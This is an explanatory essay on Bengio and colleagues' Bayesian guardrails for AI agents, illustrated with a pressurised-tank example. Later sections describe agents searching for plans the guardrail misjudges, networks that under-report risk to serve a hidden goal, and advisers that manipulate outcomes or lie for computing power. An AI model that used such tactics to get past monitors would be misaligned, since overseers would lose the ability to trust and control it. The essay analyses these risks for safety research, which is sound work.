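|---|---|---|---|
| Sound weld | 0.04 | 0.001 | −3.73 |
| Hairline crack | 0.06 | 0.2 | +1.37 |
| Faulty gauge | 0.12 | 0.9 | +4.19 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.103 | +0.78 |

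If the weld is sound, which is the most likely case, refusing makes the plant more dangerous. A guardrail that measures only the risk of acting can't account for the danger of refusing.

With log-odds, a single limit M that blocks a large increase in probability also blocks a trivial one that has the same change in log-odds. An increase from one in a million to 2.2 in a million also raises the log-odds by 0.78, and so does an increase from 0.5 to 0.69. A plant's operators could ignore changes below some very small probability, or use C and M together.

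The comparison also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, which is reasonable when the system merely withholds an answer. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries risk, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative default action or policy. At the tank, the default might be to shut down the line and let the gas out slowly, at a risk of 0.01. Measured against that default, raising the pressure adds 2.43 to the log-odds instead of 0.78. The choice of default can therefore determine whether the action is allowed, even when nobody disputes the action's risk.

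### The exploding bandit

The oracle paper tests its guardrails in a small simulation of a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. The simulation has ten arms, and each arm has or lacks each of ten features. The agent can see the features but doesn't know which of them increase the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and the actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

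Each of the ten features either adds to the reward or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible reward vectors. Each vector is a theory with the same prior probability. The agent updates its posterior after every reward and picks arms at random, favouring those with a higher expected reward.

The bandit explodes, and the episode ends, if a single reward exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the expected reward of the best arm, about 4.1 when averaged over all possible features and reward vectors. They chose this limit so that the most profitable arms would also be the most dangerous, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

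| Paying features of the arm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion per pull | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail at several values of C. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail blocked every arm. One guardrail used the average over the theories, one used the largest-product rule, and one used the worst case over the plausible set, with various values of α. The fourth used the true reward vector, to show what a guardrail could achieve with perfect knowledge.

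When C was small, the guardrails that used the average or the truth prevented all or nearly all explosions. When C was 0.1, the agent often blew itself up under both guardrails, because small risks add up over 25 steps. The agent generally earned less with the guardrail that used the average than with the one that used the truth.

The results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. With α near zero, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions by refusing nearly all actions, so the agent earned little. With intermediate values, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than the average. With α near 1, it seldom refused anything, and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more reward by taking more risk, up to a point, but with C at 0.1 and a high α, it died so early that its earnings began to fall.

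With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem behind the plausible set gives a 95% guarantee only if

α < 0.05 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.00005

A calculation for the first step shows how restrictive such an α is. All 1,024 theories start with equal weight, so all of them are in the plausible set. In the worst case for any arm, every feature it has yields reward. With C at 0.1, the guardrail therefore admits only arms with two features or fewer. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms has so few, and the episode ends before the agent acts. A guardrail that uses the average admits arms with up to four features and would stop fewer than 1% of episodes at the start.

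The largest-product rule was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α. This is expected at the start, when the theories have equal weights and the largest product therefore belongs to the theory that gives the highest risk.

In another test, Bengio and colleagues let the agent pick arms at random, without refusals or explosions, and checked how often the plausible set's estimate was above the true risk. The theorem gives no guarantee here once α exceeds 1/1,024, but even then the estimates were too high far more often than too low. This overall rate was misleading because the overestimates came from safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a high α usually led to an underestimate. Guardrail tests should therefore report errors on dangerous actions separately.

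With only 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The true theory is always on the list, and the simulation draws it from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumes. Under these conditions the averaged prediction is calibrated by construction, so the setup favours the average. The simulation can't show how the guardrails compare when the prior gives the true theory too little weight, which is the case the plausible set is meant for. It is better evidence of how much useful activity caution prevents, because an α that satisfies the theorem stops most of that activity even in a world this simple.

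### Learning from a mentor

A guardrail that blocks every action also prevents the collection of evidence that could make it less cautious. If nobody pulls an arm with five features, the theory that all five yield reward keeps its weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. If the mentor pulled that arm and received a reward of 2, the data would be 90 times as likely under the theory that two features yield reward as under the theory that all five do.

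The suggestion comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. For the tank, an agent with a β of 0.95 would keep the sound-weld and crack models, which have a combined probability of 0.966, and drop the faulty-gauge model. With a β of 0.97, it would keep all three.

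At each step, the agent may let the mentor act in its place. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result. For any event that has never happened and that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if β is close enough to 1.

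The proof uses theories of the kind that make a guardrail too cautious. For every such event E, there is a theory that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can count against it before E happens. If β is high enough for the agent to keep this theory, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent ever causes E first is at most

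(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true theory and c is the prior of the disaster theory divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this chance below 5% takes a β of at least 0.9999995.

The mentor's actions can rule out such theories. If an operator safely takes the tank above its record pressure, the result refutes the theory that the tank bursts there, and the agent can do the same later. The operator only has to avoid carrying out dangerous plans, and doesn't have to recognise every one.

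The mentor therefore has to make every risky first attempt. The theorem also covers welcome events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do something new and useful. If the mentor never tries it, the agent may never do so. The results about performance hold only in the limit and don't establish how long the learning takes. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models, and the true model has to be in the set. Bengio and colleagues mention mentors as a plausible approach, but haven't proved a limit on how much a guardrail with a mentor would still refuse.

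### Who sets the threshold

The theorems don't determine C. The 2025 plan says the guardrail should decide according to "our risk tolerances", and Dalrymple and colleagues say society's criteria for risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. They suggest society could set a curve showing the tolerated yearly frequency of accidents of each size. A regulator could then derive C from the curve.

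Suppose the regulator tolerates one rupture of such a tank in 10,000 years, and the agent changes the pressure 1,000 times a year. A limit of one in ten million per change is then strict enough, because the risks over a year add up to at most one in 10,000. An averaged risk of 0.103 is about a million times that limit. If one theory gives a 0.9 risk of rupture, the average can meet the limit only if that theory's posterior is below about one in nine million. Thresholds like 0.05 or 0.15 make the arithmetic easy to follow, but they are too high for routine actions at any real plant.

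The 2026 paper sets one limit for each answer and another for the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues point out a less obvious drawback of lowering the overall limit, which is that more of the possible trained networks usually then count as dangerous. This can weaken the argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network.

A fixed C also ignores what an action is good for. If success is worth b and harm costs L, expected utility theory recommends acting whenever the probability of harm is below

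b ÷ (b + L)

With the earlier values of b = 1 and L = 15, the limit is 0.0625. If the tank supplies oxygen to a hospital and b is 5, the limit rises to 0.25, and a risk of 0.103 is acceptable. A guardrail with C fixed at 0.0625 would reject the action in both cases.

There are good reasons not to let C vary freely with the benefit. The people who profit from higher pressure may not live next to the plant. An agent that estimates the benefit itself could get a dangerous action approved by exaggerating it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, leaving no further pressure to optimise, and an open-ended trade of harm against profit can't be satisfied in that way. A regulator could still account for benefits by setting a separate C in advance for each class of action, with a higher one for emergency oxygen than for routine production.

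## When the truth is not among the theories

A well-chosen threshold gives little protection if every theory behind the risk figure is wrong. The bounds in the oracle paper rest on realizability, the assumption that the true theory τ* is on the system's numbered list of theories, M, and has a prior above zero:

τ* ∈ M and P(τ*) > 0

A theory covers everything the system might observe, so it counts as true only if it matches the real probabilities exactly, for the noise in the gauge and the habits of the operators as well as for the weld.

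In their 2026 paper on honesty, Bengio and colleagues similarly require at least one causal model in their set to be correct, meaning that the prior conditioned on that model gives exactly the true probabilities. Their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, so such a language can express every known scientific model.

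This is a good reason to think the language can express any theory a scientist might write down. But known scientific models are approximations, and the requirement is an exact match. A real system also searches far fewer theories than its language can describe, and a theory the search can never reach effectively has a prior of zero.

### A world that contains the system

When a guardrail refuses an action, it changes what the agent does, and so what the gauges record. A complete theory of the plant must therefore predict the guardrail's answers. To predict them exactly, the theory would have to reproduce the guardrail's calculation, which covers all the theories, including that one. The computer would have to hold this calculation as well as a model of everything else in the plant.

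A forecast can also make itself wrong by influencing the event it predicts. Suppose an operator reads the system's forecast of the probability that he will raise the pressure, and raises it exactly when that probability is below 0.5. Any forecast the system announces will then be wrong, because a number below 0.5, such as 0.3, makes him certain to raise the pressure, and any other number, such as 0.7, makes him certain not to.

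Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that modelling is harder when the predictor is part of the world it models. They treat each released answer as an intervention, so the network learns to answer questions like "what would the operator do if the system announced 0.3?", which has a definite answer. The program around the network then looks for a number that would still match the network's prediction after it was announced. There may be several such numbers or none. For the contrary operator there is none, and the closest candidate, 0.5, differs from the resulting prediction by 0.5.

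This keeps the posterior well defined, because the training data are already fixed when the system makes its announcements. But it doesn't show that any model in the set is correct.

### Growing certain of an underestimate

Suppose the plant's safety rule counts any gas vented through the relief valve as harm. Each pressure increase vents gas with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The system has only two theories of the valve, with equal priors. The probability of venting is 0.4 under one and 0.8 under the other. Before any data, the averaged risk is 0.6, which is correct, and the worst case is 0.8.

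As data come in, the posterior favours the theory with the smaller relative entropy from the truth. Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and here it measures how much log-probability a theory loses per observation, on average, compared with the truth. For a true probability p and a theory's probability q,

D = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

This is 0.081 for the theory that gives 0.4 and 0.105 for the theory that gives 0.8. Both are wrong by 0.2, but the 0.8 theory is penalized more because it assigns a probability of only 0.2 to an increase without venting.

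On average, each observation adds this difference, about 0.0236, to the log-odds in favour of the 0.4 theory. With α at 0.01, the 0.8 theory leaves the plausible set once the odds against it pass 99 to 1. That takes an average of ln 99 ÷ 0.0236, or about 195 observations. The middle columns of the table assume a record in which exactly 60% of the increases vented gas.

| Increases observed | Posterior of the 0.8 theory | Averaged risk | Chance that only the 0.4 theory is in the plausible set |
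|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.235 | 0.494 | 33% |
| 200 | 0.009 | 0.404 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^(−11) | 0.400 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 7 × 10^(−52) | 0.400 | 97% |

Individual records vary widely. One observation moves the log-odds by 0.69 in one direction or 1.10 in the other, so luck can hide an average drift of 0.0236 for a long time. After 200 increases, there is still a 36% chance that the 0.8 theory is ahead.

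In the long run, though, the data make the guardrail worse. With C at 0.5, it correctly refuses the action at first, whether it uses the average or the worst case. Later it assigns almost all its probability to the theory that the risk is 0.4, so it allows an action whose true risk is 0.6.

The direction of the error can depend on a small difference in the true probability. If that probability were above about 0.613, the posterior would settle on 0.8 instead, and the guardrail would be too cautious. Bayes' rule gives more weight to theories that fit the data better, regardless of which mistake is more dangerous.

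The 0.4 theory predicts about 80 ventings in 200 increases, but the typical record has 120, almost six standard deviations too many. An engineer who counted the ventings would reject the theory. Bayes' rule still gives it a posterior of 99%, because the rule only compares the theories on the list with one another.

### What the closest theory can guarantee

Statisticians call a set of theories misspecified when it leaves out the truth. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), when the theories are separate, like those of the valve, the posterior concentrates on the one closest to the truth if every theory has a prior above zero, all the relative entropies are finite and one theory is closer to the truth than any other. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for much larger sets. Their version requires enough prior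 weight near the closest theory and a limit on how complex the set is.

Bengio and colleagues remark in the oracle paper that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted in the same way. If the true theory is missing, the combined posterior probability of the closest theories tends to one.

A wrong theory is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who fits a curve to noisy data can still recover the right curve after wrongly assuming that the noise is normally distributed. But a guardrail often depends on the chance of rare extremes. Suppose the pressure in a tank really follows the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. A normal theory fitted to enough data gets the average and the spread right, but it gives a reading more than five standard deviations above average a chance of about one in 3.5 million,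 when the true chance is about one in 2,400.

The remark also doesn't restore the bound on harm. When the closest theory replaces the true one, the algebra behind the largest-product rule guarantees only that the reported risk eventually reaches the closest theory's probability of harm, which is 0.4 for the valve.

Adding a margin to the reported probability can correct some of this error. If harm is the thing observed and the closest theory has relative entropy D from the truth, that theory's probability of harm differs from the true one by at most √(D ÷ 2), by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. For the valve, this margin is 0.201, slightly more than the actual error of 0.2, so adding it to the reported 0.4 would give a valid bound of 0.601. But calculating the margin requires D, which depends on the unknown truth. A tally can show that D is large, but it can't show that D is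 small for an action nobody has tried.

The posterior may also fail to settle. The oracle paper gives a case that amounts to a valve with a true probability of 0.5 and two theories equally far from it, such as 0.4 and 0.6. The log-odds between the theories follow a random walk with no drift, so the system keeps swinging from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in the other, however much data it has. After 1,000 observations, there is roughly a 73% chance that it is more than 99% sure of one of them, although neither is closer to the truth.

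Convergence can also fail when the list of theories is infinite, even if the theories can be numbered. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that giving prior weight to theories near the closest one isn't always enough for convergence. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a learning problem in which the theories are classifiers, or rules for sorting cases into two classes. One classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and infinitely many others are worse. However much data it gets, a Bayesian average over the classifiers can have an error rate close to 26%, and the single most probable classifier can have one close to 36%.

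Roughly, among infinitely many bad classifiers, some always fit the past data well by luck. New data refute them, but others take their place. The prior would normally keep their probabilities low, but here every theory wrongly assumes that its errors are equally likely on all cases, which makes the prior's penalty for obscure classifiers too small. The priors in this result resemble ones that people use in practice. The oracle paper's remark therefore needs extra conditions when the list of theories is infinite, as it would be in a general world model.

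### Sets too large to number

An engineer who saw the tally for the valve would probably allow every probability from 0 to 1 instead of only 0.4 and 0.8. These values are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list can include them all. A smooth prior over them gives each exact value a weight of zero. Since α must be less than δ times the true theory's prior, it would have to be negative.

According to *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986), a Bayesian with a coin or an ordinary die will converge on the true probabilities as long as the prior doesn't rule them out. Convergence can fail when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as with a die that has a face for every whole number. The number of days until a valve at the plant sticks also has infinitely many possible values.

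In Freedman's 1963 example, the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so each face is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. The prior gives some weight to theories arbitrarily close to the truth, yet the posterior converges on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. This can happen because two theories can agree closely about the first thousand faces and disagree greatly about the rest. If all the prior's theories near the truth assign very wrong probabilities to the rare faces, rolls of those faces eventually lower the theories' posterior probability.

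Doob's theorem doesn't rule out a failure to converge on the truth, because it allows exceptions with a total prior of zero. In an uncountable set of theories, every theory may have a prior of zero, so the truth can be one of the exceptions, even though a Bayesian who trusts her prior will expect to converge. Diaconis and Freedman add that, in a certain topological sense, convergence fails for most combinations of prior and truth.

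Freedman had designed his prior to fail, and critics objected that nobody would use it. Diaconis and Freedman responded with priors that practising statisticians had proposed. One example estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. With a large sample, the Bayesian estimate is about equally likely to land near either of two wrong values, one on each side of the centre, while the ordinary median converges to the centre.

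Bayesian uncertainty ranges can also be unreliable. Freedman (1999) notes in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* that when a smooth theory has a fixed number of unknown quantities and plentiful independent data, these ranges contain the true values about as often as they should. He gives examples in which this fails for even the simplest models with infinitely many unknowns. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) examines what has to go wrong before a posterior can fail to converge.

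A computer can avoid uncountable sets by considering only theories that someone could write down, since these can always be numbered. The exact truth may then be missing from the list. This hardly matters for a single unknown rate. A list of rates in steps of 0.01 doesn't contain 0.605, but its closest entries are off by only 0.005. Leaving out a mechanism, such as a valve that sticks only in cold weather, is more dangerous because refining the listed theories won't add it.

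### Is the guarantee circular?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the oracle paper, argues that realizability assumes what the bound was supposed to provide. It is an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against work written with language models, so its argument has to be judged on its merits alone. Checking realizability for a system with open-ended uses would require verifying that the set contains a theory that is right about everything relevant to harm. According to the draft, this is equivalent to verifying that the world model is adequate, which is the original safety problem. The draft also argues that if realizability fails, the bound doesn't provide even an approximate guarantee.

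The charge of circularity is too strong in general, because it takes less knowledge to be sure that the truth is on a list than to know which entry is true. An urn of 1,000 balls, each red or green, can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 red balls, so an observer can list all 1,001 possibilities before drawing any. The theorem is useful in such a case because it turns a complete list into a bound on one unknown entry. Nobody can make such a list for a chemical plant, let alone for the open-ended settings the draft is meant to cover, so the objection holds there. The theorem gives no way to judge whether a list is complete.

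The draft is right that the theorem, as proved, gives no guarantee when the truth is not among the theories. The margin from Pinsker's inequality shows that a weaker guarantee is possible for outcomes the system has observed, but relying on it requires independent reasons to believe that the closest theory is close enough to the truth.

Bengio and colleagues state this assumption openly in the oracle paper, and their 2026 paper says that the posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification". The 2026 safety theorem doesn't formally need a correct model, because it measures harm under the posterior. By that measure, a guardrail that is certain of 0.4 would count as accurate about the valve.

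### A theory for everything else

The most direct remedy is to add a catch-all theory for "something else". This theory doesn't imply a probability for the data, so the designers have to invent one.

Suppose the relief valve is stuck open and causes a pressure drop on nine nights in ten, but the engineers have listed only the three original theories of the tank. They move 0.01 of the prior probability from the sound-weld theory to a catch-all for theories they haven't listed. If the catch-all gives a drop a 0.5 chance each night, it never gets ahead of the crack theory, which is wrong but fits better because it gives a drop a 0.6 chance.

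A more flexible catch-all starts with all drop rates equally likely and estimates the rate from the record. Its posterior is 0.20 after ten nights with nine drops, and 0.93 after thirty nights with 27 drops. This rise suggests that the list of theories is missing something, even though nobody has thought of the valve.

The catch-all contains no account of the tank, so it doesn't determine a probability of harm. If the designers set that probability at 1, a worst-case guardrail refuses every action for as long as the catch-all stays plausible. That is a long time, because a flexible theory that has learned the right rate predicts almost as well as the truth. If the weld were cracked and α were 0.004, the catch-all would typically take about 1,150 nights to leave the plausible set. Setting the probability of harm lower would let the guardrail permit more actions, but the number would be arbitrary.

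With infinitely many possible outcomes, a catch-all can even do harm. A world model with a catch-all mixes a flexible prior with specific theories, and Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that a flexible prior that converges to the truth by itself may fail to do so when mixed with a single specific theory.

### Learning more slowly

A tempered posterior gives the data less influence. It replaces the usual product of prior and likelihood with

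P(τ) × P(D | τ)^η

for some η between 0 and 1. With η at 0.1, ten observations count for as much as one did before.

Tempering helps with failures like the one Grünwald and Langford found, where a system too quickly gives high probability to theories that have predicted well by luck. Grünwald has since proposed methods for choosing η from the data. If the true theory is on the list, the argument from Ville's inequality still holds under tempering, so the true theory's tempered posterior is still unlikely to fall far below its prior. The drawback is that at η = 0.1, a system with good theories needs about ten times as much data to rule out the bad ones.

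It doesn't help with the valve. At η = 0.1, the 0.8 theory typically leaves the plausible set after about 1,950 observations instead of 195, but the posterior still converges on 0.4. When η is 0.06 or less, Ville's inequality also guarantees that the closest theory, which is the one that underestimates the risk, is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight.

### Smaller theories and vaguer ones

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a theory to describe everything. Bengio and colleagues hope that partial theories, besides being easier to search for, could remove the need for a single correct model of the whole world. A partial theory of the valve might predict only whether an increase vents gas, given everything recorded beforehand, without describing the weather or the operators.

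The proof about the true theory's posterior carries over to this simple kind of partial theory, because the proof uses only the probability of the next observation. Realizability then requires only that one theory on the list be right about venting, which is much easier to believe. But that theory must still be right in every situation where the guardrail uses it. The plant also needs a partial theory for each danger, and there is none for a harm that nobody anticipated. Nobody has yet proved a bound for the looser explanatory stories that Bengio has in mind.

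Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, makes the theories vaguer instead. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. One hypothesis might put the chance of venting between 0.5 and 0.7 and allow it to change from one increase to the next. The true value of 0.6 fits this hypothesis, although nobody had to specify it. Within each set, the agent prepares for the worst case, as a maxmin chooser does.

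If the truth lies within one of the hypotheses, an agent that learns well is guaranteed to eventually do about as well as that hypothesis's worst case permits. This weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, since a true probability of 0.6 would still fall outside ranges of 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.9. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the truth, but they make the agent more cautious, and the agent would learn nothing from a range of 0 to 1. The work so far is mostly mathematical, and its guarantees concern an agent's rewards over time, whereas a guardrail needs a bound on the risk of a single action.

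### Guarantees without a prior

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, measure how wrong a predictor has been. They work with any predictor and don't need a prior or a true theory.

Suppose a program predicts the peak pressure after each increase, and the engineers have records of 99 past increases that it wasn't trained on. They calculate how far each actual peak exceeded the prediction and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next increase is like the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest past error. If that 95th error is 0.4 bar and the program predicts a peak of 7.2 bar, the engineers can be at least 95% confident that the peak will be no higher than 7.6 bar. This guarantee holds even if the program predicts poorly, though the margin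 will be wider.

"Like the others" means here that the data are exchangeable, so every order of the same observations is equally probable. This condition is slightly weaker than independence with a fixed distribution, but a plant can easily violate it. Steel ages, and an agent may propose a pressure higher than any in the records. An agent that searches through many plans may also favour those for which the program's predictions are too low, and then the chosen plan isn't like the past ones even if nothing else has changed.

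The 5% is also an average over all increases, so the program could be wrong on every increase in freezing weather and still meet it, if freezing weather is rare enough. Strict limits also require many past cases. With 99, the lowest error rate the method can certify is 1%. A regulator might set a limit of one in ten million for routine changes of pressure, and the engineers would need at least 9,999,999 past cases to certify that.

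## Whether a trained network reports the posterior

The bounds on harm apply to the exact posterior, but a guardrail at a real plant would get its risk figures from a neural network trained to estimate that posterior. Suppose the exact averaged risk of raising the tank's pressure is 0.103, the guardrail's threshold is 0.05, and the network's estimate is 0.02. The guardrail then allows an action it should have blocked.

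That error could have several causes. The network may have approximated the posterior poorly, as any trained network will on some questions. The agent may have tried many proposals and settled on one that the network misjudges. Or the network may have acquired a goal that a rupture would advance, and may report a low figure to further that goal. A margin on the threshold deals with poor approximation if the engineers know how large the errors get. It helps much less against an agent that searches for the largest errors, and little against a network that can make its errors as large as its goal requires.

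### When an agent searches for the errors

Suppose the network wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous plans, and its errors are independent. An agent that keeps proposing new dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved after 1,000 proposals and over 99% after 5,000, even though the network's error rate stays the same. The agent doesn't need to understand the guardrail to get past it, because any training that rewards it for approved plans pushes it towards plans that the network misjudges.

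Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail has no hope in a completely adversarial contest, because neural networks always make some mistakes. One of his remedies is to have the network estimate how reliable each answer is and refuse when it is unreliable. If this caught 99% of the wrong approvals, the agent would need about 69,000 proposals for an even chance of success, up from about 690. But the reliability estimate also comes from a neural network, so a persistent agent could still find a plan on which both estimates fail. The plant would also need to limit how many refusals an agent can receive before an operator steps in.

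Bengio's other remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network that answers two kinds of question, and to stop the agent from optimising where the guardrail is uncertain. This works only when the same developers build both, so it doesn't cover the first use he has in mind, which is a guardrail around existing agents that other companies have trained.

Companies already use AI monitors, but Bengio sees a weakness in both common types. A small network may be easy to fool, and a language model as capable as the agent may be dishonest. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He suggested that a less intelligent monitor built in a very different way might still be more likely to raise an alarm. This is a reason to want such a monitor even if its mathematical guarantees turn out to be weak.

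### Training without a stake in the outcome

Training an adviser to be honest by rewarding it whenever its forecasts come true also gives it a reason to influence events. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for an event with a probability of 0.7 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99, so it scores better when events are more predictable. At the plant, an adviser could get the tank emptied with one false alarm, accept a bad score for it, and then score almost perfectly on every later question about ruptures. Bengio described more extreme cases to 80,000 Hours, in which the system lies to obtain more computing power or gets rid of people because they are hard to predict.

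Bengio and colleagues therefore train the network on a fixed dataset and forbid any training signal that depends on the real, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers. They call this consequence-invariant training. The rule applies to choosing among saved versions of the network as well as to updating its weights. Engineers would break it if they tried two versions at the plant for a month each and kept the one with the more accurate forecasts, because that version may have done better by influencing the operators. They may instead compare the versions on the fixed data. They may also add events from the trial to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records.

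If the network underestimates the chance that reporting 0.02 would lead to a rupture, training penalises it for departing from the posterior, but not for the rupture. A company could find it hard to follow the rule against training on consequences, since replacing a predictor because customers disliked its answers would mean choosing its successor partly on the basis of those answers' consequences.

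Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a network the same as the counterpart obtained by swapping futures that share the same past and have equal prior probability. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the announced forecast influences the direction. Up and down are otherwise symmetrical. To steer the number towards +5 from everywhere, a network would have to favour upward moves at both +3 and −3. A network with this symmetry can't do that, because any preference it has at +3 is reversed at −3. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

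Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but the protection depends on there being suitable events to swap. "The tank ruptures" can't be swapped with "the tank holds", because their probabilities differ. The swap needs another event that is as likely as the rupture and that users could also put into words, and they don't analyse how often one exists. They add that the property is difficult to test from outside, and that its exact relation to the plain rule still needs work.

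### Counting the dangerous networks

Training that gives a network no reason to cause harm could still produce a dangerous one by accident, and the main safety theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this. It compares using the network's answers, after the guardrail has checked them, with withholding every answer. Suppose that under the exact posterior, the tank has a 0.001 chance of rupturing within a year if the system withholds every answer, and a 0.02 chance if the plant uses the network's answers. Using the answers then raises the log-odds of a rupture by about 3.0. Bengio and colleagues call a network dangerous if this rise exceeds a limit, A_safe, that the designers choose, so this network is dangerous if A_safe is 1.

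Training starts from random weights and reduces a loss, which is zero only if the network matches the posterior on every question in a fixed set. The theorem sorts networks into narrow bands of similar loss and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

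At every step of training,

P(the network is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here is an invented case with three bands, at the step where training has increased the dangerous shares the most.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training | Factor | Chance that the trained network is in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 in a million | 2 in a million | 20 | 0.90 |
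| Middle | 1 in a million | 5 in a million | 5 | 0.09 |
| High | 4 in a million | 4 in a million | 1 | 0.01 |

R_shell is 4 in a million, from the high band, and C_bad is 20, from the low band. The bound is therefore 80 in a million, or one in 12,500. The actual probability is

0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.29 in a million

The bound is about 35 times too high because it combines the worst share with the worst factor, even though they come from different bands. An appendix to the paper gives a tighter bound by treating each band separately.

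In each band, the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the average over the bands.

A simpler result in the paper covers only the end point of training. If the network's answers converge on the posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, then the trained system becomes safe too, whatever C_bad is. The main theorem addresses the possibility that training may pass through dangerous networks before it converges, or stop at one.

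### What is proved and what is argued

The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and it doesn't show that either factor is small. If training made every network in the low band dangerous, C_bad would be 10 million and the bound would be 40, which rules nothing out.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 healthy users. The guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the networks in a band would make any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

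0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example relies heavily on independence, and a single flaw in a neural network can affect thousands of answers. If one network in 1,000 underestimates every kind of harm, and this makes it dangerous, R_shell is at least 0.001 however many messages there are. They expect such widespread errors to put a network in a different loss band. But R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, so moving the problem to a higher band doesn't remove it. The sharper version helps if trained networks rarely end up in that band.

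They also argue from geometry that random errors are unlikely to concentrate on a particular harm. A network's errors can vary in about as many directions as there are questions, while a particular harm depends on far fewer. If 100 of a million directions matter for the harm, a random pattern of errors has on average one ten-thousandth of its squared size in those 100, and much larger shares are exponentially rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss.

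The argument for expecting C_bad to be modest is that consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous networks. Training could still favour them by accident if some feature it responds to, such as gradient size, correlated with danger.

The theorem compares trained networks with random ones in the same loss band. Bengio explained the intuition to 80,000 Hours by asking, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A random network with a very low loss would already be a capable predictor, so the comparison is less reassuring than his question suggests. He also said in the interview that adding noise to the training helps to secure the guarantees, but the paper leaves the effect of noise on C_bad to future research.

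Nobody can compute either factor directly. Researchers could search for dangerous networks among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, since the search might have missed them.

### Harms outside the theorem

A single underestimate is enough to burst the tank. If 1% of the networks in a band would make that mistake, and the mistake makes them dangerous, R_shell is at least 0.01 and the argument from coordinated errors does not help. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones, such as an AI system escaping human oversight or gradually concentrating money or power in a single actor's hands.

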